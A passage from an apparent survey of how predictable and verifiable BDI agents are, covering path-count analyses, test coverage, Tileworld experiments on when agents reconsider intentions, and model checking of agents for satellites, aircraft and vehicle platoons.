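Most of the growth comes from recovering after failure, as the second row shows. Each of the two top plans can succeed in 16 ways and fail in 31. If the first plan the agent tries succeeds, there are 2 × 16 = 32 routes to the goal. The agent can also fail at one plan and then succeed at the other, which adds 2 × 31 × 16 = 992 routes. One layer higher, the numbers being multiplied are in the millions. The code for the tree with 62 actions would fit on a few pages, but testing its successful paths alone would take about two hundred years at a thousand tests a second.

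Winikoff and Cranefield call their assumption of perfectly regular trees unrealistic, and they checked whether the huge number of paths depends on it or on runs with implausibly many failed actions. When they counted only runs in which at most a tenth of the actions fail, the tree with 363 actions still had about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths. They also tried a program whose goal has two plans, one a single action and the other an action followed by the same goal. It has about 38 trillion successful paths of up to 62 actions. These counts assume that the agent has one goal and works on its subgoals one at a time, so they leave out some sources of variety.

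### More behaviours, fewer failures

The extra paths exist because the agent keeps trying after a failure, and Winikoff and Cranefield also calculated how much this helps. They used trees with three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, and assumed that each action had a 5% chance of failing. The last column also assumes a 5% chance that the agent finds no usable plan each time it looks for one.

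| Layers of goals | Goal fails, no failure handling | Goal fails, with failure handling | With failure handling, plans sometimes unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.64% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 72% | 0.81% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.86% | 16.5% |

Without failure handling, a larger tree has more actions that could each ruin the whole attempt. With failure handling, the top goal fails only if all three of its plans fail. In the three-layer tree, each of these plans fails about one time in five, so all three fail about one time in 125.

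The 0.81% figure assumes that failures are independent. A storm that stops the trains may also stop the buses and make cycling impossible, and then three plans offer little more protection than one. The last column shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when plans are sometimes unusable, although a 12.8% failure rate is still far better than the 86% the same agent would have without failure handling. These figures measure whether the agent achieves its goal, not whether it behaves correctly, so they show an improvement in only one part of reliability.

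Failure handling makes an agent more likely to succeed but harder to predict. An agent that gives up after its first failed plan has few possible behaviours and usually fails, while one that recovers may do so by any of trillions of routes. Failed runs are especially hard to test because there are more possible failed runs than successful ones, yet they rarely occur. Winikoff and Cranefield considered keeping the trees shallow or switching failure handling off, but rejected both because they would remove the flexibility that makes people choose BDI agents. They suggested building safeguards around the agent and adding formal methods such as model checking, though in 2014 model checking could handle only quite small agent programs. They compared the safeguards to airlines providing a co-pilot, since examiners can't certify that a pilot will act properly in every situation.

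### Checks against a platform, a workflow and ordinary code

Winikoff and Cranefield checked their model against real software by writing two small trees in JACK, a commercial BDI platform descended from PRS. A test program forced every possible choice of plan and every possible action failure. JACK produced 6 paths for one tree and 162 for the other, as the model predicted.

Finding a real application was harder, because few published accounts describe an agent's plans in enough detail. The one analysed manages business processes at the carmaker Daimler, and its published diagram shows 57 goals. The system offers alternatives only in its bottom layer, which limits the number of possible paths. Even so, with one action per plan it has 294,912 successful paths without failure handling and about 966 billion with it. With four actions per plan, the number with failure handling rises to 3 × 10²⁰.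 The calculation used only the shape of the tree, because the running system was not available, and it covers a single application.

The Daimler engineers' experience, described on a page that Winikoff and Cranefield reproduce, is better evidence of whether developers can foresee a program's behaviour than the count is. The engineers wanted one model to handle ten test scenarios but struggled to find context conditions that worked for all of them. Setting one variable to "true" could activate many goals, start some plans and skip other goals. Plans could also switch goals off and on, which created dependencies "not visible at the goal-hierarchy level", so someone reading the goal diagram would have missed them.

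Any sizeable program has many paths, so Winikoff and Cranefield compared each tree with ordinary procedural programs that had as many statements as the tree had actions. These programs contained only statements and if-then-else choices, with no loops. A program with *m* statements can have at most roughly 3 to the power *m*/3 paths, which it reaches with a chain of three-way choices. For 62 statements the maximum is about 7 billion paths, while the BDI tree with 62 actions has 6.33 trillion successful paths. Few programs come near this maximum. Of the 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, only 32 have the maximum of 12 paths, and the average is 4.4.

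### Covering every branch instead

Software companies rarely try to test every path. A weaker standard, branch coverage, requires only that the tests take each branch at least once, in any combination. Winikoff (2016) repeated the analysis with this standard in *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, and the number of tests required fell from extremely large to manageable.

Branch coverage needs fewer tests than path coverage when subgoals follow one another. Suppose a plan has two subgoals in sequence, and the agent can achieve each in 4 ways and fail each in 2. There are 26 paths, 2 in which the first subgoal fails and 4 × 6 = 24 in which the agent achieves it and goes on to the second. Branch coverage needs only 8 tests. Two cover the ways the first subgoal can fail. The other six cover all the ways the second can succeed or fail, and between them also use all four ways of achieving the first.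 Branch coverage doesn't reduce the number of tests for a single goal with one-action plans, so the example with three plans still needs all 21.

In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) then compared BDI agents with procedural programs that can also recover from errors by using exception handlers. In the table, 1% of the procedural statements, rounded up, are handlers, which is at the top of the range found in surveys of real object-oriented code.

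| Actions or statements | BDI agent | Procedural program, no handlers | Procedural program, with handlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 363 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

The procedural figures are the largest possible for each size. The BDI agent needs more tests in three of the four rows, though by much smaller margins than before, and fewer in the third. By this measure, much of the difficulty seems to come from the ability to recover from errors, which ordinary programs can also have. When paths were counted instead, BDI programs were still harder to test, even compared with procedural programs built to make exception handling as bad as possible.

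The BDI figures include cases where a goal fails because no plan passes its context condition. If some plan is always usable until the agent has tried them all, the smallest tree needs 78 tests instead of 141. Failure handling also affects the number of tests much less than the number of paths. Switching it off in the tree with 363 actions lowers the number of tests from 2,961 to 378, but it reduces the number of paths by a factor of about 10^100.

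Branch coverage can miss failures that depend on what the agent did earlier. Suppose the go-home agent plans to get home and then walk or cycle to an evening class. In one test, it cycles home and cycles to the class. In another, it takes the bus home and walks to the class. Both succeed, and together they cover cycling and walking to the class. Neither covers the case where the agent takes the bus home and then decides to cycle, with its bicycle still at the office. Winikoff notes that agents are probably more sensitive to history than ordinary programs, because their surroundings keep the effects of earlier actions. This supports the stricter standard, and textbooks treat branch coverage as a minimum even for ordinary software. The full version of the paper, in *Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*, a workshop volume edited by Baldoni, Müller and colleagues (2016), describes one standard as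 pessimistic and the other as optimistic, and concludes that the feasibility of testing a whole BDI program "remains unsettled".

### Letting programs write the tests

Researchers have tried to reduce the work by automating it. *Agent Design Consistency Checking via Planning* (Yadav, Thangarajah and Sardina, 2017) checks an agent's design before anyone programs the agent. Its example is a bookseller whose requirements include checking the stock before taking payment, but whose design contains no such step. The method turns the design into a planning problem, and an automated planner looks for a run of the agent that goes through the required steps in order. If none exists, the planner can skip or swap steps for a penalty, and these changes point the designer to the likely mistake.

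The test covered 16,088 randomly generated cases, with a limit of ten minutes each. For the largest designs, which averaged about 39,000 plans, the planner finished 52% of the cases, while two model checkers finished fewer than 5%. A planner can cope with designs of this size because it needs to find only one suitable run. A successful result therefore shows that the bookseller can check its stock before taking payment, but it may not do so in every run. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems*, tested a finished application against short descriptions of what users and the system should be able to do, and found requirements it did not meet.

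Recent work on language-model agents suggests that developers often miss even the weaker standard. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the harnesses of ten widely used open-source agents. A harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tools, manages its memory and decides what happens next. In the parts that depend on the model's output, the developers' tests covered 41% of branches on average, ranging from 7% to 83% across agents. The researchers also planted small faults in this code, and the tests caught only about a third of them. The tests missed some faults even in code they had run, so covering a line or a branch did not guarantee that a test would detect an error there.

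Error recovery was among the least tested functions. In a sample of decision points, the tests covered every outcome for only 18% of those that handled errors, compared with 38% of those that handled the model's tool calls. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they follow a fixed format, while recovery depends on everything that has happened earlier in the run. Winikoff made much the same point about history in BDI agents. Xiong and colleagues' own test generator, which gives a language model the rules that the parts of a harness must follow, found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown.

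### Do many paths make an agent unpredictable?

A large number of paths rules out exhaustive testing, but it doesn't by itself make behaviour hard to predict. A program that sorts twenty different numbers by comparing them in pairs takes a different path for each of the 2.4 quintillion possible input orders. Its output is still predictable because one general argument covers every order. Predicting a property of a BDI agent's behaviour likewise depends on whether there is a general argument for that property. There is one, for example, for the prediction that the go-home agent will never take a taxi.

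The count also gives every path equal weight. In the tree with 62 actions, a run without failures takes 13 actions. If each action has a 5% chance of failing, 51% of runs have no failures, and all of those follow one of 128 paths out of nearly 25 trillion. Winikoff and Cranefield also allowed the agent to try plans in any order, because different plans may be usable at different times. If both plans were always usable and the interpreter always tried them in the same order, the formulas would lose their factors for order, and the number of successful paths would fall from 6.33 trillion to about 12.5 million. A designer can therefore make an agent much more predictable without giving up failure handling, at least in stable surroundings.

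Many of the remaining paths may differ in ways that don't matter. An agent that tries the train and then the bus follows a different path from one that tries only the bus, but both get home by bus. The count also leaves out some important differences because it ignores the values of variables, so paying £10 and paying £10,000 can be the same path. Winikoff and Cranefield left open whether the behaviours form patterns that would let one test cover many of them.

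Researchers have begun to sort differences between runs of language-model agents in this way. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools an agent uses from the arguments it gives them, so two payments of different amounts count as the same procedure with different details. *GraphACM* (2026) describes a method that merges equivalent situations from repeated runs into a single graph. Runs that reach the same situation by different routes join at that point in the graph, which shows where the agent acted differently in the same circumstances.

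None of this work gives a count for a learned agent that can be compared with the 6.33 trillion. A neural network performs nearly the same arithmetic for every input, so a single test would cover almost all the branches in the model's code but reveal very little about its behaviour. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes other measures, including the share of available tools that an agent uses during testing, but a tool counts as used after one trivial call. Path counts can therefore help compare BDI agents with ordinary programs, but they can't show whether explicit goals make an agent more or less predictable than a learned one.

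Researchers can run a learned agent repeatedly to see how much its behaviour varies. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents based on four language models 8,000 times on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions. When an agent used at most two sequences for a question, it was right 82–87% of the time, and when it used four or more, 41–65%. The gap remained after Mehta controlled for the difficulty of the questions. More variety went with lower accuracy in these agents, whereas much of the variety in a BDI agent comes from recovering after something has gone wrong. A BDI agent's plan library limits what the agent can do, but Mehta's figures describe only the runs that took place and set no limit on what the same agent might do with another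 question.

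## Laboratory experiments on when agents should keep their intentions

Counting the paths through a program shows how much an agent's behaviour could vary, but not which design choices determine its behaviour. To find out, researchers put agents with the same goal into the same artificial world and changed one setting at a time. Most of this work concerned how firmly an agent should hold to its intentions. Rao and Georgeff's axioms specify when an agent may drop an intention, but not how often it should stop to check whether to do so. Each check takes time, during which the world may change.

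### A world built for experiments

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, described a simulated robot that pushes tiles around a grid and scores points by filling holes with them. The robot has to steer round obstacles, and objects appear and disappear while it works. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best rule for dividing time between thinking and acting to depend on the environment, so they let experimenters adjust both the agent and the world.

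Tileworld is deliberately artificial. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* (Pollack) describes the aim as trading realism, at least in the short run, for enough control to experiment systematically. The trial with the robot Flakey had shown that PRS could run a robot in a real building, but it could not show how Flakey would have done if it had reconsidered its plans twice as often, because nobody could replay the same journey with only that setting changed. In Tileworld, an experimenter can replay the same run thousands of times, changing only that setting.

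### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, put a PRS agent into a simplified Tileworld without tiles, where it scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. They varied how fast the world changed, how long the agent took to make a plan, and how committed it was to its plans. A bold agent finished its plan before making another, a cautious agent replanned after every step, and a normal agent was in between. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the score it could have achieved, and averaged five games for each data point.

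Suppose a hole is ten moves away, each move takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. A cautious agent plans before every move and needs 30, by which time the hole may have gone. But if the hole vanishes after the third move, the bold agent walks seven more steps to an empty square, while the cautious agent turns to another hole straight away. If planning takes no time, both agents need ten units to reach a hole that stays put.

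Bold agents did best when planning took a long time. When planning was quick, cautious agents did as well as bold ones in fast-changing worlds, where targets often disappeared before the agent arrived.

Kinny and Georgeff then let the agent replan early if its target vanished, and with this rule the bold agent did best throughout. This suggests that cautious agents had gained mainly by noticing vanished targets rather than by reconsidering everything at regular intervals. The rule resembles Rao and Georgeff's single-minded commitment. Leask similarly summarises the experiments as showing that agents that gave up impossible intentions at once beat blindly committed agents in most cases, and that the most effective agents reconsidered in response to certain changes in the world. However, the agent always knew that its target had gone without having to check. A robot that had to drive over and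 look would need time to find out, and the bold agent's lead might shrink.

### Where commitment pays most

Pollack thought the original Tileworld gave an agent too little to deliberate about, since every goal was of the same kind and filling a hole earned the same points however the agent did it. In an extended version, tiles and holes have shapes, and matching them earns more points. The agent can carry several tiles at once, but doing so burns fuel faster, and it has to visit a filling station. It can also earn points by building stockpiles of tiles at particular places.

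Pollack used this richer world and a strategy called filtering to repeat and extend Kinny and Georgeff's work. An agent that filters tends to ignore new options that conflict with goals it has already adopted, unless one looks important enough to trigger an override. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed one interrupted its work to weigh every change it perceived. The experiment included 51 trials for each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, or 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent needs to move one unit of distance.

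Stronger commitment tended to bring higher scores, but above a certain level more commitment did not help, and below another, less commitment did no further harm. The next table compares the most and least committed agents at some of the rates tested. The t value is the difference between their average scores divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Values above about 1.7 would occur less than one time in twenty if commitment made no difference.

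| Rate of change | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t value | 1.12 | 3.15 | 5.73 | 7.00 | 3.16 | 2.26 | 0.71 |

The difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. At the slowest rate, scores varied widely from trial to trial, partly because the agent could sometimes complete every task, and this variation hid any effect of commitment. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly every task. The advantage was also largest at intermediate rates, reaching roughly 0.1 on a scale where the best agents scored about 0.65.

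Pollack explains the peak by two losses that both grow as the world speeds up, one from time spent thinking and the other from ignoring good opportunities. In a slow world, few new options arise and the agent has time to consider them all, so ignoring some saves little. As options arrive faster, the agent loses more by stopping to think, and filtering helps more. But in a very fast world, the agent can complete only a small share of the available tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores matters more. Within the range tested, the most committed agent's average score never fell below the least committed agent's. Pollack expected a similar tradeoff between the two losses in other domains.

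### Letting the agent decide when to reconsider

In all these experiments the programmer fixed the level of commitment before the run. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, published in 2001, let the agent choose. Their method treats deliberation as one more action the agent could take, and compares its estimated value with that of the next step in the plan. In the simplified Tileworld this becomes a short rule. The agent keeps moving if

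distance to the target < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

and otherwise it reconsiders. The more holes have probably appeared, the more likely it is that one of them is closer than the target. The agent does not see when or where holes appear when it applies the rule. It estimates their number from the rate at which the world changes, which the programmer supplies.

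In Schut and Wooldridge's world, a new hole appeared every 60 to 240 time steps, 150 on average. Suppose the agent's target is 11 moves away and the average distance is 8, ignoring small changes as the agent moves. If the world takes 30 steps for each of the agent's moves, a new hole appears about every five moves. Under the rule, the agent never reconsiders and goes straight to its target. If the world takes 60 steps per move, a new hole appears about every two and a half moves. After three moves, the expected number of new holes is 1.2, and 8 ÷ 1.2 is about 6.7. This is less than the 8 moves left to the target, so the agent stops to reconsider. The goal, target and rule are the same in both cases, and only the number of time steps per move is different.

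Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with bold and cautious ones on a 20 × 20 grid, in 25 trials of 15,000 steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did best at every rate of change. The bold agent beat the cautious one when the world changed slowly, but the cautious one did better than the bold one once the world made about 28 steps for each move by the agent. As planning time increased, the adaptive agent's effectiveness approached the bold agent's, and the cautious agent fell behind because it planned after every step.

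Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent became less committed as planning took longer, which seems at odds with Kinny and Georgeff's finding that boldness helps when planning is slow. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen in the world during a longer planning period, so replanning sooner becomes attractive. Their Tileworld rule also omits planning time, although their general theory subtracts a penalty for it. The agent therefore considers the holes that may have appeared while it was planning, but not what it will lose by planning again.

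Schut and Wooldridge admit that their assumptions are demanding, since the agent must know how the world changes and the pattern of change must stay the same. *Reasoning about Intentions in Uncertain Domains* (Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons, 2001) later replaced the rule with a policy calculated before the run. According to Leask, the resulting agents were steadier in their commitment and more effective, but their total costs were higher.

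Predicting these agents requires knowing much more than their goal, which in the simplified Tileworld was always to score by reaching holes. Whether an agent abandoned a hole halfway depended on its replanning rule, how long it took to plan and how fast the world changed. Some replanning rules also make an agent easier to predict than others. An observer who can read a bold agent's plan knows its moves until the plan ends. With a cautious agent, the observer can be sure only of the next move, because a closer hole may then appear. The adaptive agent falls between them, and predicting it requires the same estimates that the agent uses. When planning took no time, the agent with the best scores was therefore harder to predict than the bold agent.

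### BDI agents against calculated policies

In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons tried to measure how far commitment strategies fall short of the best possible behaviour, which comparing the strategies with one another cannot show. They treated Tileworld as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists every state the world can be in, the probable results of each action in each state, and the rewards. An algorithm can then calculate a policy, which is a table giving the best action for every state.

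The table soon becomes too large. On a grid with *n* squares to a side, the agent can be on any of the *n*² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are *n*² × 2 to the power *n*² states. A 4 × 4 grid has 1,048,576 states. A 5 × 5 grid has about 839 million, which is near the limit for direct calculation, and a 7 × 7 grid has about 10¹⁶.

Simari and Parsons therefore had to simplify the problem. One version of their agent considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another combined the solutions for four overlapping 4 × 4 grids into a window that moved with the agent. They compared these versions with Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive BDI agent, running each model 20 times at each rate of change.

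| Grid | Result |
|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | The best approximate policy, using the three nearest holes, beat the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could plan for free |
| 20 × 20 | The BDI agent was far better in slow worlds and never worse; the gap almost closed in very fast ones |

On the larger grid, the BDI agent could take account of every hole, while the other agent's window let it see only three squares in each direction. Simari and Parsons call the work preliminary and their approximations somewhat crude, so a better approximation might still beat the BDI agent on a large grid. The second result does show why a designer might accept a BDI agent's imperfect choices when calculating the best ones is infeasible.

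Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, trace the imperfection to the fact that a BDI agent usually chooses an intention before looking for a plan. It therefore commits before considering how much effort success will take or how likely it is. If it could always choose the best intention and then the best plan, its actions would match those of the best policy, apart from ties. The Tileworld agent falls short because it heads for the nearest hole. When two holes are equally near, it ignores whether one has several others beside it.

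An agent that follows a policy can also be predictable without an explicit goal, because anyone who knows the state of the world can look up its next action in the policy's table. To infer a goal from the policy, Simari and Parsons start at the current state and follow the policy's actions, assuming that each has its most likely result, until they reach a state more valuable than those around it. They treat that state as the agent's intention. A BDI agent stores its intention explicitly, but its next action may depend on a reconsideration rule elsewhere in the program.

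### Closed doors and imperfect knowledge

The agents in the 1991 experiments knew the state of the whole grid without using any time or resources to observe it, and their plans for reaching a hole were always correct and complete. They could fail because a target vanished or because they were too slow, but not because they misread a sensor or followed a faulty plan. Leask reports that Schut and Wooldridge, in later experiments, also varied how much of the world the agent could see and how reliably its actions worked. The world's rate of change still had the strongest influence on the agent's effectiveness.

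In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues considered the worlds in these experiments rather simple compared with those a real robot faces. Their example is Milou, a robot that collects potato crisps from rooms A and B of a factory and takes them to a laboratory. If the door to room A is closed and Milou can't detect that its plan has failed, it "will circle forever" outside. In Tileworld, by contrast, the agent can tell from the grid whether its target is still there.

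Parsons and colleagues combined a BDI program with a navigation system that rates the current plan from 0 to 1. In a simulated run with some sensor noise, the robot Milou found the door to room A closed, and the rating fell to 0. The navigation system found another route, but it led through a cluttered corridor and rated only 0.2. The BDI program then changed the plan to visit room B first. The run illustrates the design but doesn't measure how often it works. The design also adds another setting that isn't part of the goal of fetching crisps, which is how far the rating must fall before the robot changes its plan.

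Researchers have not agreed on a general rule for when agents should reconsider their intentions. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, finds that the sufficiently detailed proposals are either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. Schut and Wooldridge's rule, which counts holes and distances, is too task-specific. Cariani proposes instead that an agent should reconsider when an option incompatible with its current intention is valuable enough on a dimension the agent can assess with almost no computation. For a Tileworld agent, this might be the distance to a new hole. The designer would still have to choose the dimension and decide how much value is enough, and an observer would need to know both choices to predict the agent's behaviour.

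These experiments measured how well agents scored, but none tested whether a person could predict what an agent would do. Scores can't replace such a test, because agents that behave differently may score the same. When planning took the most time, for example, Schut and Wooldridge's bold and adaptive agents were about equally effective, but the adaptive agent made far fewer moves.

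## What can be proved about an agent that reasons from stated goals

A proof can sometimes guarantee how an agent will behave on every run, which average scores and tests cannot. The usual method for BDI programs is model checking, in which a computer searches every state the program can reach for a violation of a stated property. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues have applied it to programs for satellites, unmanned aircraft and convoys of vehicles. Their proofs establish what an agent will choose, given what it believes, but other evidence is needed to show whether the choice will have the intended effect.

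### How the checker searches a BDI program

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) set out the method in detail in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. They write their agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language whose interpreter is a Java program. Their checker, Agent Java PathFinder, runs that interpreter in a special version of the Java virtual machine, so it examines the program that will control the vehicle. Wherever the program could go more than one way, the checker follows one branch, then goes back and follows the others. Many other model checkers examine a separate mathematical description of the program, which is much faster, but the description may be inaccurate.

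Someone must then write down the property to check. Dennis and colleagues do this in temporal logic, where □ again means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", and add operators for the agent's state of mind.

| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
| G f | f is among the agent's goals |
| I f | f is among its goals and it has selected a plan for f |
| A f | The last action that changed the environment was the agent doing f |

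Rao and Georgeff defined intention in their logics in terms of possible worlds. Here the checker reads the agent's memory to determine whether the agent intends something. This is possible because the program stores goals and beliefs under names, which is a practical advantage of an explicit architecture.

The checker also needs a model of the agent's environment. Dennis and colleagues list every report that could reach the agent from its sensors or from other agents, and allow any combination of them to arrive each time the agent acts. Some combinations are absurd. In a study of cruise control, for example, the checker considered a driver who was braking and accelerating at once, though a faulty sensor could report that. If a property holds for every combination, it holds however the environment behaves, as long as the agent receives only reports on the list. This takes a great deal of searching,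 because ten yes-or-no reports already make 1,024 combinations at each action.

The checker can refute the claim that something bad never happens by finding a single bad state. To refute the claim that something good eventually happens, it must find a run that ends or goes on forever without the good thing happening. The checker assumes a finite number of states, so an endless run must return to an earlier state, and the checker can look for that loop. When it finds a violation, the programmer can see what the agent believed and intended at that point.

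### A collision property, step by step

Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, checked an agent that directs a simulated unmanned aircraft from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another. The British Rules of the Air require two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. The researchers expressed this as:

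□(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

The property being checked is that whenever the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched to the flight phase "emergency avoid". The agent polls its subsystems in turn for information, including the fuel gauge, the route planner and the detect-and-avoid sensor. Each time it polls that sensor, the checker follows one branch with an intruder and another without. If the report of an intruder arrives while the agent is waiting for a taxi route, and no plan covers that combination, the agent might keep polling forever without changing phase. The checker would find this loop.

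The formula contains no term for "right" or for distance. A separate planner steers the aircraft to the right once the phase has changed, and the researchers assume that the planner works and that the sensors are accurate. They use the same formula for two other rules, which require a commander to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision and forbid aircraft from flying dangerously close together. They justify this by saying that changing phase is the only thing this agent can do about an intruder. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about the design and the law, which the checker cannot assess.

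A property can also be about intention. Dennis and colleagues describe a robot that lifts rubble off a trapped person until its sensors report that the area is clear. Nobody can prove that the robot will ever believe the person is free, because the sensors may never give that report. The researchers did prove that once the robot believes it knows where the person is, it will eventually either intend to free the person or believe the person is free already:

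B human(x, y) ⇒ ◇(I free(human) ∨ B free(human))

Webster and colleagues list 23 properties for the aircraft, some from the Rules of the Air and the others from interviews with experts about good airmanship. An early version of the agent failed to meet one requirement. The researchers traced the error, corrected the program and checked it again.

### What the checker found, and how long it took

The satellite study by Dennis and colleagues gives the clearest figures. Each satellite had to take up a position in a formation and switch to a spare fuel line if one broke. The table shows the number of states in the search and the running time on a laptop.

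| Situation | Property, in short | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no faults | If planning and flying succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster may break | The same, if the break is repairable and the repair works | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters may break | If planning succeeds, it eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
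| Leader of four satellites, one formation | If all four respond, it eventually believes they are in line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader of four satellites, two formations | If all four respond, it can always get them from a square into a line, as far as it believes | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

These programs are small by commercial standards, but the possibility of faults soon made them hard to check. The researchers wanted to prove the repair property for all three thrusters together, but the search became too large to set up in a reasonable time. This growth is known in model checking as state-space explosion. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends writing the model and choosing the properties carefully to limit it.

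The satellite program is a good test of whether verification is worth the effort, because its developers had not written it with verification in mind and had already tested it in simulation, with a "gremlin" that broke the hardware at chosen moments, and on physical satellites in a test facility. The checker still found missing plans. In one case, the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre when it received a report of another broken thruster. In another, it had repaired a thruster that then broke again. Both cases arise during recovery from an earlier failure, which is especially difficult to test.

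Model checking can also expose conflicts between rules that are sensible on their own. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues chose two rules that could conflict in this way: turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on, and make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise. Their agent, which had 36 plans, normally gave priority to avoiding the collision. When the researchers removed that priority, the agent began a right turn to avoid the other aircraft and then turned left to follow its route, and the checker caught the error. Finding a planted fault is weaker evidence than finding unknown faults, as happened with the satellites, but this fault closely resembles the goal conflicts that BDI platforms leave to the programmer.

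In the same study, checking a rule took milliseconds in simplified models of the aircraft's control system but minutes or hours for the BDI agent. The researchers accepted the delay because the agent language made complex decisions easier to express.

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) found a harder limit in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*. In a platoon, a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically. One property they checked was that a vehicle never starts changing lane to join if it never believes that the leader has agreed. AJPF needed about 12 hours to check some of the properties of a single agent. The verified program left out two procedures that a platoon would need when its radio links became unreliable, one for keeping it safe during a temporary communication delay and one for dissolving it if the delay was permanent. With those added,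 AJPF could not verify any property.

### From choices to outcomes

An engineer would like to prove □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues instead prove □B¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. They say their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". For example, a checker could prove that the go-home agent never cycles when it believes it is raining, but the agent would still crash on the ice.

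Three things can therefore go wrong after a successful proof. The agent's beliefs may be false, its actions may not work, or the property may be the wrong one. The first two can be added to the proof as explicit assumptions, and another of Dennis and colleagues' examples shows how. A robot searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. The checker proves that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. The researchers then assume that:

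- the robot believes it sees a person exactly when it is in the person's square;
- the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there;
- the person stays in one square.

It follows that the robot will find the person. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares that the robot has just left. The conclusion is now about the world, but it depends on assumptions about the world that model checking the agent does not establish.

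Other kinds of proof can sometimes replace an assumption. Loos and colleagues had proved mathematically that cars will not collide if each follows certain rules, including a formula for the safe distance to the car in front. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent that also pursued the speed limit and obeyed its driver, and showed that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe:

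□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe)

The agent's other goals never override the safety rule, even when the driver presses the accelerator. Together the two proofs come close to a guarantee about real cars, if the program calculates the safe distance correctly and the cars respond as the equations predict.

Kamali and colleagues divided the platoon in a similar way. They checked each agent's decisions, allowing messages to arrive at any time or never. They then used a faster tool, Uppaal, to check the timing of a leader and three vehicles, with each agent reduced to its inputs and outputs. The timing checks took less than three seconds and showed, for instance, that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds if each manoeuvre takes as long as engineers estimate. They also proved that the two sets of results together hold for the whole system. The method depends on keeping beliefs and deadlines separate,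 so it cannot handle a requirement that an agent come to believe something within five seconds. The researchers built the timing model by hand, so it may differ from the program. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added a third layer for the stretch of road that each vehicle occupies or is about to claim.

When an assumption is usually but not always true, a probabilistic checker can calculate the consequences. In the study with the conflicting turns, Webster and colleagues gave a simplified aircraft a sensor that recognised an oncoming object 95% of the time. The aircraft avoided the object as required on only 87% of runs. The rate is probably lower than 95% because some runs include more than one encounter, and the chance of recognising every object falls to about 90% with two encounters and 86% with three.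 *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) extends this approach by using small simulations to estimate the probabilities for a model of an unmanned aircraft and its surroundings. The results are closer to what a regulator wants to know, but their accuracy depends on the estimates.

### Winikoff's doubts

In *Assurance of Agent Systems*, Winikoff (2010) accepted that formal verification has a role but thought researchers were taking too narrow a view of it. One doubt was whether they were verifying the right properties. A property that requires something to happen "eventually" can be too weak, because it sets no deadline. An agent satisfies the aircraft property, for example, even if it switches to "emergency avoid" long after the other aircraft has gone by. Requiring success can be too strong, because some goals are impossible in some circumstances. Requiring success only when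 some sequence of actions would achieve the goal can still be too strong. If a prize lies behind one of two doors and the agent may open only one, a successful action always exists, but the agent cannot know which it is.

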